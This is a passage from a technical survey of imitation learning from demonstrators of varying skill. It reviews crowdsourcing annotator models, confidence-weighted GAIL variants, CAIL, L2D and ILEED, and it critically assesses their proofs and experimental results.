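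The team tested this with 240 photographs, asking 40 online workers per photograph whether they could see a duck. Some photographs showed ducks, some showed geese or grebes (which look somewhat like ducks), and some showed no birds. The fitted vectors fell roughly into three groups. Workers in one group separated ducks from everything else, those in another also counted grebes as ducks, and those in the third counted both grebes and geese as ducks. The inferred labels were 75.4% correct, compared with 68.3% for majority voting and 60.4% for GLAD.

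GLAD's result is weak, given that answering "no duck" every time would have scored 58.3%. GLAD has no parameter for a bias toward yes, so it probably overestimated the ability of annotators who consistently made the same mistake, such as calling a grebe a duck. In separate simulations, Welinder and colleagues found that GLAD did worse than majority voting when the annotators' biases varied widely. Estimating skill can therefore make the labels worse if the model of annotator error is wrong.

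Beliaev and colleagues took ILEED's pair of vectors from this work. One vector describes the skills a state requires, the other describes the skills a demonstrator has, and their inner product determines the demonstrator's expertise level in that state. A demonstrator can therefore be good at approaching a junction but bad at parking. The formula omits the threshold $\tau_j$, which described bias in the earlier model.

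### From labels to demonstrations

To apply these models to imitation, we could treat each state as an item and each action as an answer. However, most states in a dataset of demonstrations have only one action from one person. Forty people looked at each bird photograph, but two drivers almost never arrive at a junction with exactly the same position and speed.

When each item has only one answer, workers' answers to the same item can't be compared. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017) point out in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* that ordinary EM then starts by taking each single answer as the majority vote, and concludes that every worker is perfect. For demonstrations, assuming that every demonstrator is perfect results in behavioral cloning, which is what ILEED becomes when every expertise level is 1.

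They compare each worker with a shared model instead of with other workers. They train a classifier on all the workers' answers, treat its predictions as the true labels, and estimate each worker's confusion matrix by comparing the worker's answers with those predictions. They then retrain the classifier, weighting each possible label by its posterior probability given the answer and the worker's matrix, and repeat. An answer from a worker who guesses at random ends up giving every category equal weight, so it has no influence on training. This works if each worker labels enough items, even when no two workers label the same one.

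Imitation methods use the same substitute, with a policy as the shared model. Suppose Ana and Ben each drive through thousands of similar junctions, never at exactly the same speed. A policy fitted to their pooled recordings gives braking the highest probability. Ana brakes 90% of the time and Ben 50%, so their rates of agreement with the policy equal their accuracies. If the pool instead consists of one driver like Ana and two like Cleo, the policy's most probable action is to coast, and the scores are reversed, with 10% for Ana and 90% for the other two.

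A shared policy can also fail for reasons unrelated to wrong aims. If it is flexible enough to memorize each recording, it matches every demonstrator's actions, so they all look perfect again. If only one demonstrator visits some region of the state space, the policy learns how to act there from that person alone, so their mistakes there never show up as disagreement.

This second failure is more likely when estimating skill, because a demonstrator's actions determine which states they see next. Mislabeling one photograph doesn't change the next, but a driver who brakes too late reaches the bend too fast, and swerving may then be the best action left. Scoring each state separately would count the swerve as skillful, although a better driver wouldn't have needed it. GLAD treats difficulty as a property of the item, but some of the difficulty poor drivers face results from their own earlier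 actions.

The trained policy has the same problem once it acts, which is the compounding error of behavioral cloning. Tangkaratt and colleagues considered extending the two-coin model directly to continuous actions, with a shared policy and a noise level for each demonstrator, but rejected the idea for this reason. They expect errors to compound more than usual when the demonstrators differ in skill. Their method instead shares a reward function across states and uses reinforcement learning to find a policy for it.

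Successive actions also violate the independence assumption more than labels do. In robomimic, one three-second hesitation produces 60 nearly identical actions. A method that counts them as 60 separate answers will greatly overstate the certainty of its estimate of that operator's reliability.

Whether a photograph contains a duck has one right answer, but a driver can safely pass an obstacle on the left or the right. A model with one true label per item would have to mark one of those choices as a mistake. ILEED avoids this by replacing the hidden label with a hidden distribution over actions, the optimal policy, which can give both sides a high probability. It still describes a demonstrator's behavior as that distribution plus random noise, so no level of expertise in the model quite fits someone who always passes on the right.

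## Weighting demonstrations by confidence scores

Annotator models estimate how reliable each person is. Another approach ignores who made a recording and puts a weight $w$ on each trajectory, or on each state-action pair within it. The weighted cloning loss is

$$L_w(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D} w(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a\mid s).$$

Setting every weight to 1 gives ordinary cloning, and a weight of 0 removes a pair from the training data. Two recordings by the same person can have different weights, so this approach can handle data like Can-Paired, where one operator recorded both the good and the deliberately bad demonstrations.

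### The correct weight

Let $p(s,a)$ be how often a pair occurs in the pooled data, and $p_{\text{opt}}(s,a)$ how often it would occur under the optimal policy. The correct weight is the ratio

$$w(s,a) = \frac{p_{\text{opt}}(s,a)}{p(s,a)}.$$

When we average over the pooled data, $p$ cancels, so the learner trains as if every recording came from the optimal policy. In the pool of Ana and Ben, the drivers brake 70% of the time at the junction. The optimal driver always brakes, so braking gets a weight of 1/0.7, or 1.43, and coasting gets zero. In the pool of one Ana and two Cleos, braking gets a weight of 2.73. The right weights therefore correct for wrong aims as well as random errors, but they can't teach the learner an action that nobody demonstrated.

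The ratio depends on the state as well as the action. If a driver brakes too late and then swerves skillfully, the swerve starts from a state that an optimal driver never reaches, so it gets a weight of zero. This avoids rewarding people for escaping their own mistakes, but the weighted data contains no examples of recovery for a cloned policy to learn from.

*Imitating from auxiliary imperfect demonstrations via Adversarial Density Weighted Regression* (Zhang, Zhuang et al., 2024) puts density-based weights directly into the cloning loss, which avoids reinforcement learning. Most of the earlier methods put their weights into GAIL.

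### A few confidence labels

We don't know $p_{\text{opt}}$, so the ratio has to come from somewhere else. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, get it from confidence scores. They treat the data as a mixture in which a share $\alpha$ comes from the optimal policy:

$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{opt}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{non}}.$$

The confidence score $c(s,a)$ is the probability that a pair came from the optimal part of the data. By Bayes' rule, $p_{\text{opt}} = c\,p/\alpha$, so the correct weight is $c/\alpha$, and the average confidence estimates $\alpha$. If a third of the data is optimal, a pair with confidence 1 gets weight 3, and a pair with confidence one third gets weight 1.

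A confidence score is the probability that an action came from the optimal demonstrator, which is slightly different from the probability that the action is right. Suppose Ben and an optimal driver supply equally many recordings. Braking makes up 75% of the actions, and two thirds of that braking comes from the optimal driver, so the correct confidence for braking is 0.67. A person asked to rate braking would probably give it a 1, because it is the right action. Wu and colleagues argue that people can judge behavior they couldn't perform, as basketball fans judge players, which makes scores cheaper to collect than expert demonstrations.

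Scoring every pair would still be expensive, so their first method, 2IWIL, starts with scores for a small part of the data and trains a classifier $g$ to predict the rest. A pair with a confidence of 0.8 counts as 0.8 of an optimal example and 0.2 of a non-optimal one. With a logistic loss $\ell$, its contribution is

$$c\,\ell(g) + (1-c)\,\ell(-g) = c\,[\ell(g)-\ell(-g)] + \ell(-g).$$

The last term doesn't contain the score, so training can also average it over unlabeled pairs, which makes the estimate less noisy. The second step runs GAIL with the weight $c/\alpha$ on every demonstrated pair, using predicted scores for pairs without human scores. Errors in the predictions carry over into this step.

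Their other method, IC-GAIL, doesn't predict scores at all. It mixes the learner's behavior $p_\theta$ with the non-optimal part of the data, in the same proportions as the dataset:

$$p' = \alpha\, p_\theta + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{non}}.$$

If $p'$ matches $p$, the non-optimal parts cancel and the learner's behavior must equal the optimal part. GAIL's classifier therefore compares the whole dataset with the mixture $p'$. The labeled pairs, weighted by $1-c$, approximate the non-optimal part, and the unlabeled pairs need no scores.

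When $\alpha$ is small, the learner makes up little of the mixture and gets a weak training signal. Wu and colleagues therefore raised its share to 0.7 in their experiments, where $\alpha$ was about one third. This changes the solution, so that an exact match would give a learner whose behavior is only 48% optimal, compared with 33% for plain GAIL. IC-GAIL still reached near-optimal performance in four tasks, which this calculation doesn't explain.

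The tasks involved controlling simulated bodies, such as a running four-legged "ant". Equal amounts of data came from an optimal policy and two partly trained ones, and 20% of the state-action pairs had confidence scores. Both methods clearly outperformed GAIL trained on the same data without scores, though their advantage was smaller on the two-legged Walker2d. 2IWIL learned faster, while IC-GAIL tended to end up with a better policy.

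The scores came from a classifier trained in advance on the demonstrations, not from a person. On the ant task, both methods tolerated random noise added to the scores, but random noise partly averages out. A rater who shared Cleo's preference for arriving early would make the same error every time. Later comparisons don't test the effect of such errors either, because *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) reran both methods with normalized reward in place of human confidence.

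### Weights from GAIL's own classifier

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Weight Imperfect Demonstrations*, propose WGAIL, which needs no confidence scores. The advantage $A(s,a)$ is how much better an action is than the demonstrators' average in that state. They prove that weighting state-action pairs by $\exp(A/\kappa)$, with $\kappa > 0$, gives a policy at least as good as the demonstrators' pooled policy. The target policy is therefore an improvement on the demonstrators' but not necessarily optimal.

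The advantage is unknown, so they replace it with $\log \pi(a\mid s)$, the log-probability of the action in the pooled data. Combining this with the formula for an ideal GAIL classifier $D$ gives

$$w(s,a) = \left[\left(\frac{1}{D(s,a)}-1\right)\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]^{\frac{1}{\kappa+1}}.$$

A state-action pair gets a large weight if the classifier rates it as very likely to have come from a demonstration and the learner is already likely to take that action. Training starts with every weight at 1, then alternates between updating the weights and updating the policy. The weights stop changing after a while because the formula assumes a near-perfect classifier, which is most plausible early in training.

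The replacement for the advantage assumes that common actions are good. Wang and colleagues point out that the resulting target is a lower-temperature version of the pooled policy, so WGAIL is close to a majority vote. It should help with Ben's random errors but not with Cleo's wrong aim.

The tests of WGAIL used data from policies saved at different stages of training. With half the data from an optimal policy and half from a poor one, the ant ran a distance of 182 with WGAIL, 130 with 2IWIL and 114 with GAIL. 2IWIL's confidence scores were again a rough estimate based on reward. In a mixture of three policies, WGAIL's average weights for the worst, middle and best policies were 0.007, 0.141 and 0.587. WGAIL improved little on GAIL in four of five Atari games. When only 12.5% of the ant data was optimal, both methods failed.

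Pan and colleagues got less favorable results when they reran WGAIL, which scored below plain GAIL in three of eight settings. On the ant task, where 10% of the data was optimal, WGAIL averaged 972 and GAIL averaged 1,440. GAIL trained on only the optimal data averaged 5,542.

*Robust Adversarial Imitation Learning via Adaptively-Selected Demonstrations* (Wang, Xu and Du, 2021) describes a related method that uses weights of 0 or 1, so training keeps some demonstrations and drops the others.

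### When a poor policy sets the weights

WGAIL uses its current policy to help set the demonstration weights, which then determine what the policy learns next. A policy that starts out wrong can therefore get worse.

The effect is easiest to see in a simpler method described in *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023). This method repeats weighted cloning, weighting each action by the probability that the previous policy gave it. Each round multiplies the odds of braking by the odds in the pooled data. With Ana and Ben, the share of braking rises from 70% to 84%, 93% and 97%. With Ana and two Cleos, it falls from 37% to 25%, 16% and 10%, by which point Ana's recordings have almost no influence. According to the survey, the method reaches the optimal policy only if most of the demonstrations are optimal.

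*Unlabeled Imperfect Demonstrations in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2023) warns of the same drift in confidence scores when most of the data shows suboptimal behavior. Wang and colleagues argue, more optimistically, that good demonstrations resemble each other while mistakes tend to differ, so a minority of good demonstrations could still form the clearest pattern. This is plausible for ten drivers who each make different mistakes. In their ant experiment, though, all the suboptimal data came from one saved policy, which makes consistent mistakes.

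Pan and colleagues' method also trains on its own labels, and from some random starting points it becomes overconfident and rates all the demonstrators almost equally. They restart training when the ratings are too close together. A solution that swaps good and bad demonstrators would still pass this check, so they also query an expert.

### CAIL: checking the weights against a ranking

Outside information about quality can correct this kind of drift. CAIL, which Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*, uses a ranking of a few trajectories. It learns a weight for every state-action pair by minimizing two losses. The inner loss $L_{\text{in}}$ measures how well the learner imitates the weighted data. The outer loss $L_{\text{out}}$ measures how well the result agrees with the ranking. Each iteration has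 three steps:

1. Take a trial training step under the current weights: $\theta' = \theta - \mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta, w)$.
2. Change the weights to reduce the outer loss after that trial step: $w_{\text{new}} = w - \nu\nabla_w L_{\text{out}}(\theta')$.
3. Discard the trial step and take a real one under the new weights: $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta - \mu\nabla_\theta L_{\text{in}}(\theta, w_{\text{new}})$.

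If the inner loss is a weighted sum of losses $\ell_i$, one per pair, the chain rule shows what step 2 does. The weight of pair $i$ changes by

$$\nu\mu\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{out}}(\theta')^\top\nabla_\theta \ell_i(\theta).$$

A pair therefore gains weight if training on it also improves agreement with the ranking, and loses weight if training on it worsens that agreement.

The inner loss comes from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), a method related to GAIL whose classifier contains a reward function. The outer loss uses this reward to calculate a return for each ranked trajectory. When the returns put two trajectories in the wrong order, the penalty is the difference between those returns. The outer loss therefore evaluates the learned reward but not the policy's performance on the task.

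#### The convergence claim

Zhang and colleagues first prove that the outer loss never increases, provided that the loss is smooth, the steps are small, and each imitation step points in a direction that also reduces the outer loss. The last condition assumes much of what we would like to know. In the proof, they enforce it by skipping any policy update that violates it.

Their second result is a convergence rate for the weights. Over $T$ iterations, the smallest squared gradient of the outer loss with respect to the weights shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{T}$, with $\mu$ set proportional to $1/T$ and $\nu$ proportional to $1/\sqrt{T}$.

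However, the weights affect the outer loss only through a trial step of size $\mu$, so this gradient is never larger than a constant times $\mu$, a bound that appears in the proof. The gradient therefore goes to zero as $T$ grows, whether or not the weights have improved. Under these step sizes, the weights move by at most a constant times $1/\sqrt{T}$ in total, so they would stay close to their starting values in a long run. Even a zero gradient would guarantee the best weights only if the outer loss were convex in them. The support for CAIL therefore comes from its experiments.

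#### The experiments

The experiments covered four tasks: a simulated two-link arm reaching for a target (Reacher), the ant, and a simulated and a real robot arm that had to move a bottle around an obstacle. For Reacher and the ant, five policies of different quality each supplied 20% of the data. For the robot arms, the team designed demonstrations ranging from near-optimal to collisions. The team ranked 5% of the trajectories, or 10 out of 200 on Reacher. The table shows average returns, where higher is better. The oracle is the best-performing policy, included for reference.

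| Task | CAIL | 2IWIL | AIRL, unweighted | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | −7.8 | −23.1 | −25.9 | −4.3 |
| Ant | 3,826 | 3,474 | 3,016 | 4,787 |
| Simulated arm | −62.9 | −120.6 | −237.0 | −35.4 |
| Real arm | −34.3 | −52.4 | −597.8 | −31.1 |

CAIL had the highest average on every task, and both robot arms succeeded in all 100 trials. However, its advantage over 2IWIL was not statistically significant on the ant ($p = 0.14$) or the simulated arm ($p = 0.097$). Zhang and colleagues report significant results on Reacher and the real arm, but those tests compare CAIL with methods that had lower averages than 2IWIL. When they removed the optimal demonstrations from the ant data, CAIL did beat 2IWIL significantly ($p = 0.0067$).

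2IWIL was also at a disadvantage because it needs confidence scores, and the team gave it evenly spaced numbers based on the ranking, from 1 for the best trajectory to 0 for the worst. Real scores would show how much better one trajectory is than the next. The comparison therefore shows which method makes better use of a ranking, which is fair if only a ranking is available.

CAIL needed few labels. On Reacher, its return stayed between −7.1 and −8.7 whether the ranking covered all 200 trajectories or just two. T-REX, which learns a reward from rankings alone, improved from −83.7 with two ranked trajectories to −27.2 with all of them. Zhang and colleagues conclude that CAIL uses demonstrations more efficiently. But a ranking of two trajectories provides only one comparison, and it's hard to see how that could determine good weights for thousands of state-action pairs. Running CAIL with the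 two trajectories in the wrong order would show how much that comparison matters.

### Learning to Discern

All of the GAIL-based methods need to let a partly trained policy act. Kuhar, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Discern*, avoid this by using human quality labels to choose demonstrations before any policy training. Their method, L2D, starts with trajectories labeled good, okay or bad, and works in four stages:

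1. It cuts trajectories into short segments and trains an encoder to turn each one into a vector. Segments of the same quality should end up close together and segments of different quality far apart. The final segments of all trajectories should also be close, because successful demonstrations end the same way whatever their quality.
2. It trains a critic to give segments from better trajectories higher scores.
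3. It fits a bell curve to the scores at each quality level.
4. It assigns each segment of a new trajectory to the most likely level, ranks the trajectories by their share of good segments, and keeps the top ones for recurrent cloning.

Kuhar and colleagues tested this on robomimic's Square task, with 150 demonstrations labeled by quality and another 150 to choose from. When the same operators had produced both sets, 43 of the 50 demonstrations L2D chose were from the best tier. A policy trained on these 50 and another 50 good labeled demonstrations succeeded 66% of the time. This matched the result of a perfect selection and beat ILEED (54%) and random selection (44%), neither of which uses the quality labels to choose demonstrations.

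In a harder test, the new demonstrations came from different operators. L2D chose 39 good ones out of 50, compared with 27 for a version that learned only from the pairwise preferences. The policy trained on L2D's selection succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 46% for a perfect selection and 20% for a random one. L2D had therefore learned something that the better operators had in common.

L2D may partly have been detecting speed. It adds to each state its position in the trajectory, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. A 48-step segment covers 26% of an average Better demonstration and 13% of an average Worse one, so the encoder can infer the demonstration's total length. Adding this position gave the largest single improvement in separating the quality levels. Comparing L2D with simply selecting the shortest demonstrations would show how much it detects besides speed.

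The tests also omit training on all 300 demonstrations, which had a higher success rate in separate runs by Mandlekar and colleagues than even the perfect selection had here.

On a real robot, policies trained on L2D's selections stacked cubes in 8 of 10 trials, compared with 5 of 10 for random selection. For lifting, the success rates were 53% with L2D and 30% with random selection, although only 45% of the demonstrations L2D chose were high-quality. Kuhar and colleagues acknowledge that discarding whole demonstrations can waste good segments, which weighting each state-action pair would keep.

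### How much human judgment each method needs

| Method | Judgments in the main experiments | Must the policy act during training? |
|---|---|---|
| 2IWIL, IC-GAIL | A confidence score for 20% of state-action pairs | Yes |
| WGAIL | None | Yes |
| CAIL | A ranking of 5% of trajectories | Yes |
| L2D | A quality level for half of the trajectories | No |
| Pan and colleagues | Demonstrator identities and five expert answers | Yes |

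These requirements differ more than the percentages suggest. CAIL's Reacher dataset has 10,000 state-action pairs, so scoring 20% of them would take 2,000 scores, while CAIL used a ranking of 10 trajectories. L2D needed 150 labels, but each was only a choice between three levels.

Cao, Wang and Sadigh (2022), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations via Adversarial Confidence Transfer*, train a confidence predictor on scored demonstrations from a different but related environment. According to Pan and colleagues, PAIL learns a reward from people's choices between pairs, then uses that reward to weight the demonstrations and to add good trajectories from the learner.

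Raters may also disagree. Zhang and colleagues mention that a cautious rater may score the same demonstration lower than an optimistic one. A ranking by one person avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how that person uses the scale.

Even an expert may misjudge how useful a demonstration is for training a policy. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) gives the example of picking up a spoon by the edge of its head. This works for the person steering the robot, but the spoon tends to slip when a trained policy tries it. A rater who sees only the successful demonstration has little reason to give it a low score.

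*Quality over Quantity* (2026) measures usefulness to the policy more directly. It uses influence functions, which estimate how a trained model would change if one training example counted slightly more. This resembles step 2 of CAIL. The method adds up the scores within each trajectory and keeps the trajectories with the highest totals. The paper reports success rates up to 23.2% higher on robomimic and 30.0% higher on a real robot than methods that compare states and actions. However, outperforming other selection methods doesn't show that selecting data is better than training on all of it. Xu and colleagues found no statistically significant advantage for any of the curated robomimic subsets they compared with the full data.

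## Estimating expertise and policy together from demonstrator identity

Beliaev and colleagues' method, ILEED, also produces a weight for every demonstrated action. It infers these weights from demonstrator identities, without quality labels or access to the environment.

### The demonstrator model

The skills of demonstrator $i$ form a vector $\omega_i$, and a neural network $f_\phi$ turns each state into a matching vector of required skills. The expertise level is

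$$\rho_i(s) = \sigma\big(\langle f_\phi(s), \omega_i\rangle\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},$$

so it always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that the first number in each vector concerns junctions and the second concerns parking. A driver with $\omega = (3, -1)$ has an expertise level of 0.95 in a pure junction state, $(1,0)$, and 0.27 in a pure parking state, $(0,1)$. Nobody tells ILEED what the skills are. Training finds both sets of vectors. A simpler version gives each demonstrator one expertise level for all states.

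When there is a fixed set of actions $A$, the demonstrator's behavior is a mixture of the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and a random pick:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \rho_i(s)\,\pi^*(a\mid s) + \frac{1-\rho_i(s)}{|A|}.$$

Demonstrator $i$ follows the optimal policy with probability $\rho_i$, the expertise level, and otherwise picks an action uniformly at random. If the optimal policy always brakes at the junction, Ana's 90% corresponds to an expertise level of 0.8, because she also brakes in half of her random picks. Ben's level is zero. Unlike the Boltzmann model, in which worse mistakes are rarer, this model makes all mistakes equally likely.

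For continuous actions, such as a robot's movements, the policy outputs a mixture of bell curves with weights $c_k$, centers $\mu_k$ and variances $v_k$. A less skilled demonstrator has the same centers but wider curves:

$$\pi_i(a\mid s) = \sum_k c_k\,\mathcal{N}\!\left(a;\ \mu_k(s),\ \frac{v_k(s)}{\rho_i(s)}\right).$$

An expertise level of 0.25 quadruples the variance, which doubles the typical size of an error.

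### Fitting everything at once

The optimal policy is unknown, so ILEED puts a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in its place and minimizes

$$L(\theta,\phi,\omega) = -\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_i\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $D_i$ is the data from demonstrator $i$. This is the cloning loss with a separate prediction for each person. Gradient descent adjusts the policy, the state network and the skill vectors together. Beliaev and colleagues can also add a second loss, which trains the state vectors to predict the next state's vector from the current one and the action. After training, only $\pi_\theta$ has to act.

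In the example where cloning gives the best of three actions a probability of 0.6, ILEED can recover the optimal policy's 0.8 by assigning an expertise level of 0.14 to the weaker demonstrator, who picks that action 40% of the time. Over all three states in the example, cloning's average log-likelihood per action is −0.865, lower than ILEED's −0.807, because cloning fits one distribution to both demonstrators.

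But the fit in that state isn't unique, because a policy that always takes the best action would fit equally well with expertise levels of 0.7 and 0.1. The paper's proof that ILEED recovers the optimal policy therefore needs extra conditions on the state vectors.

### The weight on each action

For discrete actions, differentiating the log-likelihood of one demonstrated action with respect to the policy's parameters gives

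$$\nabla_\theta \log\!\left(\rho\,\pi_\theta + \frac{1-\rho}{|A|}\right) = w\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s), \qquad w = \frac{\rho\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\rho\,\pi_\theta(a\mid s) + (1-\rho)/|A|}.$$

Ordinary cloning has the same gradient with $w = 1$, so ILEED is weighted cloning with weights that change as training proceeds. Suppose there are four actions and the policy gives the demonstrated action a probability of 0.5. The weight is then 0.95 for a demonstrator with $\rho = 0.9$ and 0.33 for one with $\rho = 0.2$. If the probability is only 0.05, the weights fall to 0.64 and 0.05. An unusual action by a skilled demonstrator therefore still influences the policy, while the same action by an unskilled one has almost no effect.

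By Bayes' rule, this weight $w$ is also the posterior probability that the action came from the policy. The prior probability that the demonstrator is following the policy is $\rho$, and the observed action has probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ under the policy and $1/|A|$ under a random pick. Computing $w$ is therefore the E-step of expectation-maximization, as in the Dawid-Skene model, except that the hidden variable is the source of the action rather than a true label.

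An M-step would retrain the policy on the weighted data and, in the simpler version, set each demonstrator's expertise level to the average weight of their actions. Suppose Ana and Ben both start at a level of 0.5, and we start with the cloned policy, which brakes 70% of the time. Braking gets a weight of 0.58 and coasting 0.38. After one round, Ana's level is 0.56, Ben's is 0.48, and the policy brakes 78% of the time. Further rounds move Ben's level toward zero and raise the policy's braking rate to at least 90%. ILEED takes small gradient steps instead of full M-steps, but these steps start in the same direction.

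Differentiating with respect to the inner product $\langle f_\phi(s),\omega_i\rangle$ gives $w - \rho$, which is positive exactly when $\pi_\theta(a\mid s) > 1/|A|$. A demonstrator's rating therefore rises when they take an action that is more likely under the current policy than under uniform random choice. Because the ratings depend on the policy and also shape it, ILEED has the same kind of feedback loop as WGAIL.

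With one Ana and two Cleos, this loop leads to the wrong answer even with unlimited data. The best fit at the junction has a policy that coasts, expertise levels of at least 0.8 for the Cleos, and a level of zero for Ana. Its average loss is 0.45, compared with 0.57 for the best fit in which Ana is the expert.

In the continuous model with a single bell curve, each action's weight in estimating the center is proportional to $\rho/v$, so an action from a demonstrator with an expertise level of 0.9 counts three times as much as one from a demonstrator with a level of 0.3. Raykar and colleagues use the same inverse-variance weighting for numerical answers.

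### Simulated demonstrators in grid worlds

The first experiment uses four small grid worlds from MiniGrid. In Empty the agent walks to a goal, in Lava it passes through a gap in a strip of lava, in Obstacles it avoids collisions, and in Unlock it fetches a key and opens a door. Beliaev and colleagues trained a policy for each world and made ten demonstrators from it by replacing some of its actions with uniformly random ones. The data therefore follow ILEED's model exactly, with one expertise level per demonstrator.

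The table shows average rewards in the two harder environments, where the original policies score 0.95 (Obstacles) and 0.87 (Unlock). "Experts" have an expertise level of 0.99 and "novices" 0.01. Expertise levels in the spread population range evenly from 0.05 to 0.95.

| Ten demonstrators | Obstacles: cloning | Obstacles: ILEED | Unlock: cloning | Unlock: ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 expert, 9 novices | 0.18 | 0.91 | 0.15 | 0.57 |
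| 5 experts, 5 novices | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| 10 experts | 0.63 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.79 |
| Spread | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.78 |

ILEED's advantage is large with a single expert among nine novices, though not in every environment. In Empty and Lava, cloning matched ILEED in every population except the single-expert one in Empty, where cloning scored 0.81 and ILEED 0.97. GAIL was erratic, with scores from 0.01 to 0.96 on Unlock, but it had only one run per setting.

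The row with ten experts is harder to explain. ILEED beats cloning by 0.31 on Obstacles even though all ten demonstrators are equally good, so there are no differences in skill to estimate. Beliaev and colleagues show that the two losses have the same minimum when all demonstrators behave identically. The policy networks had only four units per hidden layer, so the random component may help by accounting for actions the policy cannot fit. Some of ILEED's advantage in the other rows may also come from something other than telling demonstrators apart.

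Because the errors are random, always taking the cloned policy's most probable action should also work well here. The paper doesn't specify whether its cloned policies did this or sampled their actions.

ILEED's loss has many local minima, so Beliaev and colleagues trained each policy 20 times from random starting points and kept the one with the highest likelihood. They did the same for cloning. In a separate test with 1,000 state-action pairs, they counted how often the chosen ILEED policy beat the best of ten demonstrators, whose noise levels ranged from 0 to 0.5. The claim that ILEED can outperform its best demonstrator held mainly on the easy tasks, with the chosen policy doing so in all 100 trials on Empty and 95 on Lava, but in only 29 on Obstacles and none on Unlock.

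### Human operators on Square

The second experiment uses robomimic's Square data, which comes from three tiers of operators. Beliaev and colleagues took the benchmark's recurrent cloning policy and added a learned scale for the variance of its actions. They ran ILEED three times per dataset, without restarts, and copied the cloning results from the 2021 benchmark study. The table shows success rates in percent.

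| Training data | Recurrent cloning | ILEED | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | 39.3 | 46.7 | 7.4 |
| Okay | 45.3 | 53.3 | 8.0 |
| Better | 66.0 | 72.7 | 6.7 |
| Worse and Okay | 55.3 | 59.3 | 4.0 |
| Worse and Better | 73.3 | 77.3 | 4.0 |
| Okay and Better | 74.0 | 77.3 | 3.3 |
| All three tiers | 78.0 | 78.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | 61.6 | 66.4 | 4.8 |

ILEED is never worse than cloning on average, and it beats IRIS, an offline method that also receives rewards, by 16 points. Its advantage over cloning is largest within a single tier, where the two operators have the same quality label, about half as large when two tiers are mixed, and zero when all three are. A method that works by separating good operators from bad ones should show the opposite pattern, because two operators in the same tier can still differ in skill but should differ less than operators from different tiers. The learned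 variance scale may instead make training a little better regardless of who supplied the data.

The gains are also small given that each experiment had only three runs. When Guo and colleagues repeated the benchmark's cloning runs three times, the 95% interval for the success rate was 29% to 55% on the Worse data and 54% to 69% on the Better data. ILEED scored 46.7% on Worse, well inside the first interval, and 72.7% on Better, just above the second. A stronger test would train both methods with the same code over many more runs.

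ILEED and cloning tie on the full dataset. This dataset matters most in practice, because someone using a method designed for mixed data would have no reason to discard two thirds of the recordings first.

The paper's abstract claims that ILEED outperforms competing methods in 21 of 23 settings. The 23 settings are 16 in the grid-world experiment and seven on Square. By the reported averages, ILEED has the highest score in 13, ties for the highest in eight and loses in two, so the claim appears to count ties as wins.

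### Ranking chess players

The third experiment tests the expertise estimates directly. Beliaev and colleagues took endgames with only kings and pawns from the Lichess database, a collection of online games, and divided the players by rating into five bins, each treated as one demonstrator. ILEED received the positions, the moves and the bin labels, but not the ratings or the rules of chess.

| Rating bin | Lowest | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Highest |
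|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated expertise | 0.9207 | 0.9274 | 0.9298 | 0.9328 | 0.9329 |

The order is right, which would happen by chance one time in 120. But the top two bins differ by only 0.0001, and the paper gives no margins of error. Beliaev and colleagues argue that a few percentage points of accuracy correspond to a large difference in rating, so we should expect small gaps.

Grouping the players by rating also made the task easier, because it averages away the differences between individual players and gives ILEED far more moves per demonstrator than most people would supply. Ranking individual players would be a harder and more realistic test, since nobody could form these groups in an unrated collection.

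The trained policy played poorly. According to Stockfish, a strong chess program, the policy's moves each lost the equivalent of 3.27 pawns on average, compared with 4.00 for cloning and 12.30 for random moves. These averages count a move that allows a forced checkmate as a loss of 100 pawns, so a few blunders account for most of each average. ILEED evidently didn't need a good policy to rank the bins, because the stronger players only had to follow the patterns it had learned slightly more consistently than the weaker ones did.

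### Three demonstrators with different skills

Letting expertise vary by state did not improve the results in the first three experiments, but the fourth is designed so that it should. An agent passes through three environments in turn (Unlock, Lava and Empty), and each of three demonstrators is an expert in one of them. In the other two, a demonstrator takes the expert action with probability $\beta$ and otherwise acts randomly. The demonstrators continue to the next environment even if they fail, so every environment appears in the data.

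| $\beta$ | Best demonstrator | Cloning | ILEED, one level per person | ILEED, no identities | Full ILEED |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.86 |
| 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.89 |

When each demonstrator is an expert in one of three environments and nearly useless in the other two, full ILEED scores 0.70, well above the best demonstrator. This advantage disappears if the model ignores either how expertise varies by state or who gave each demonstration. A single skill number per person hardly distinguishes the demonstrators, because each is an expert in only one environment. Without identities, the model can learn that actions are noisier in some states than in others, but not whose actions are more reliable there. This result is the clearest evidence in the paper that estimating expertise can improve a policy.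 Most of ILEED's failures were still on Unlock, so it learned two of the skills much better than the third.

ILEED's advantage over the best demonstrator disappears as the demonstrators improve. At $\beta = 0.5$, ILEED scores 0.86 and the best demonstrator scores 0.90. When all three demonstrators are experts everywhere, ILEED scores 0.89 and the demonstrators score 0.94. Cloning scores 0.88 on the same data, so this small loss probably comes from imitating with limited data and a small network rather than from estimating expertise.

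### When errors are not random

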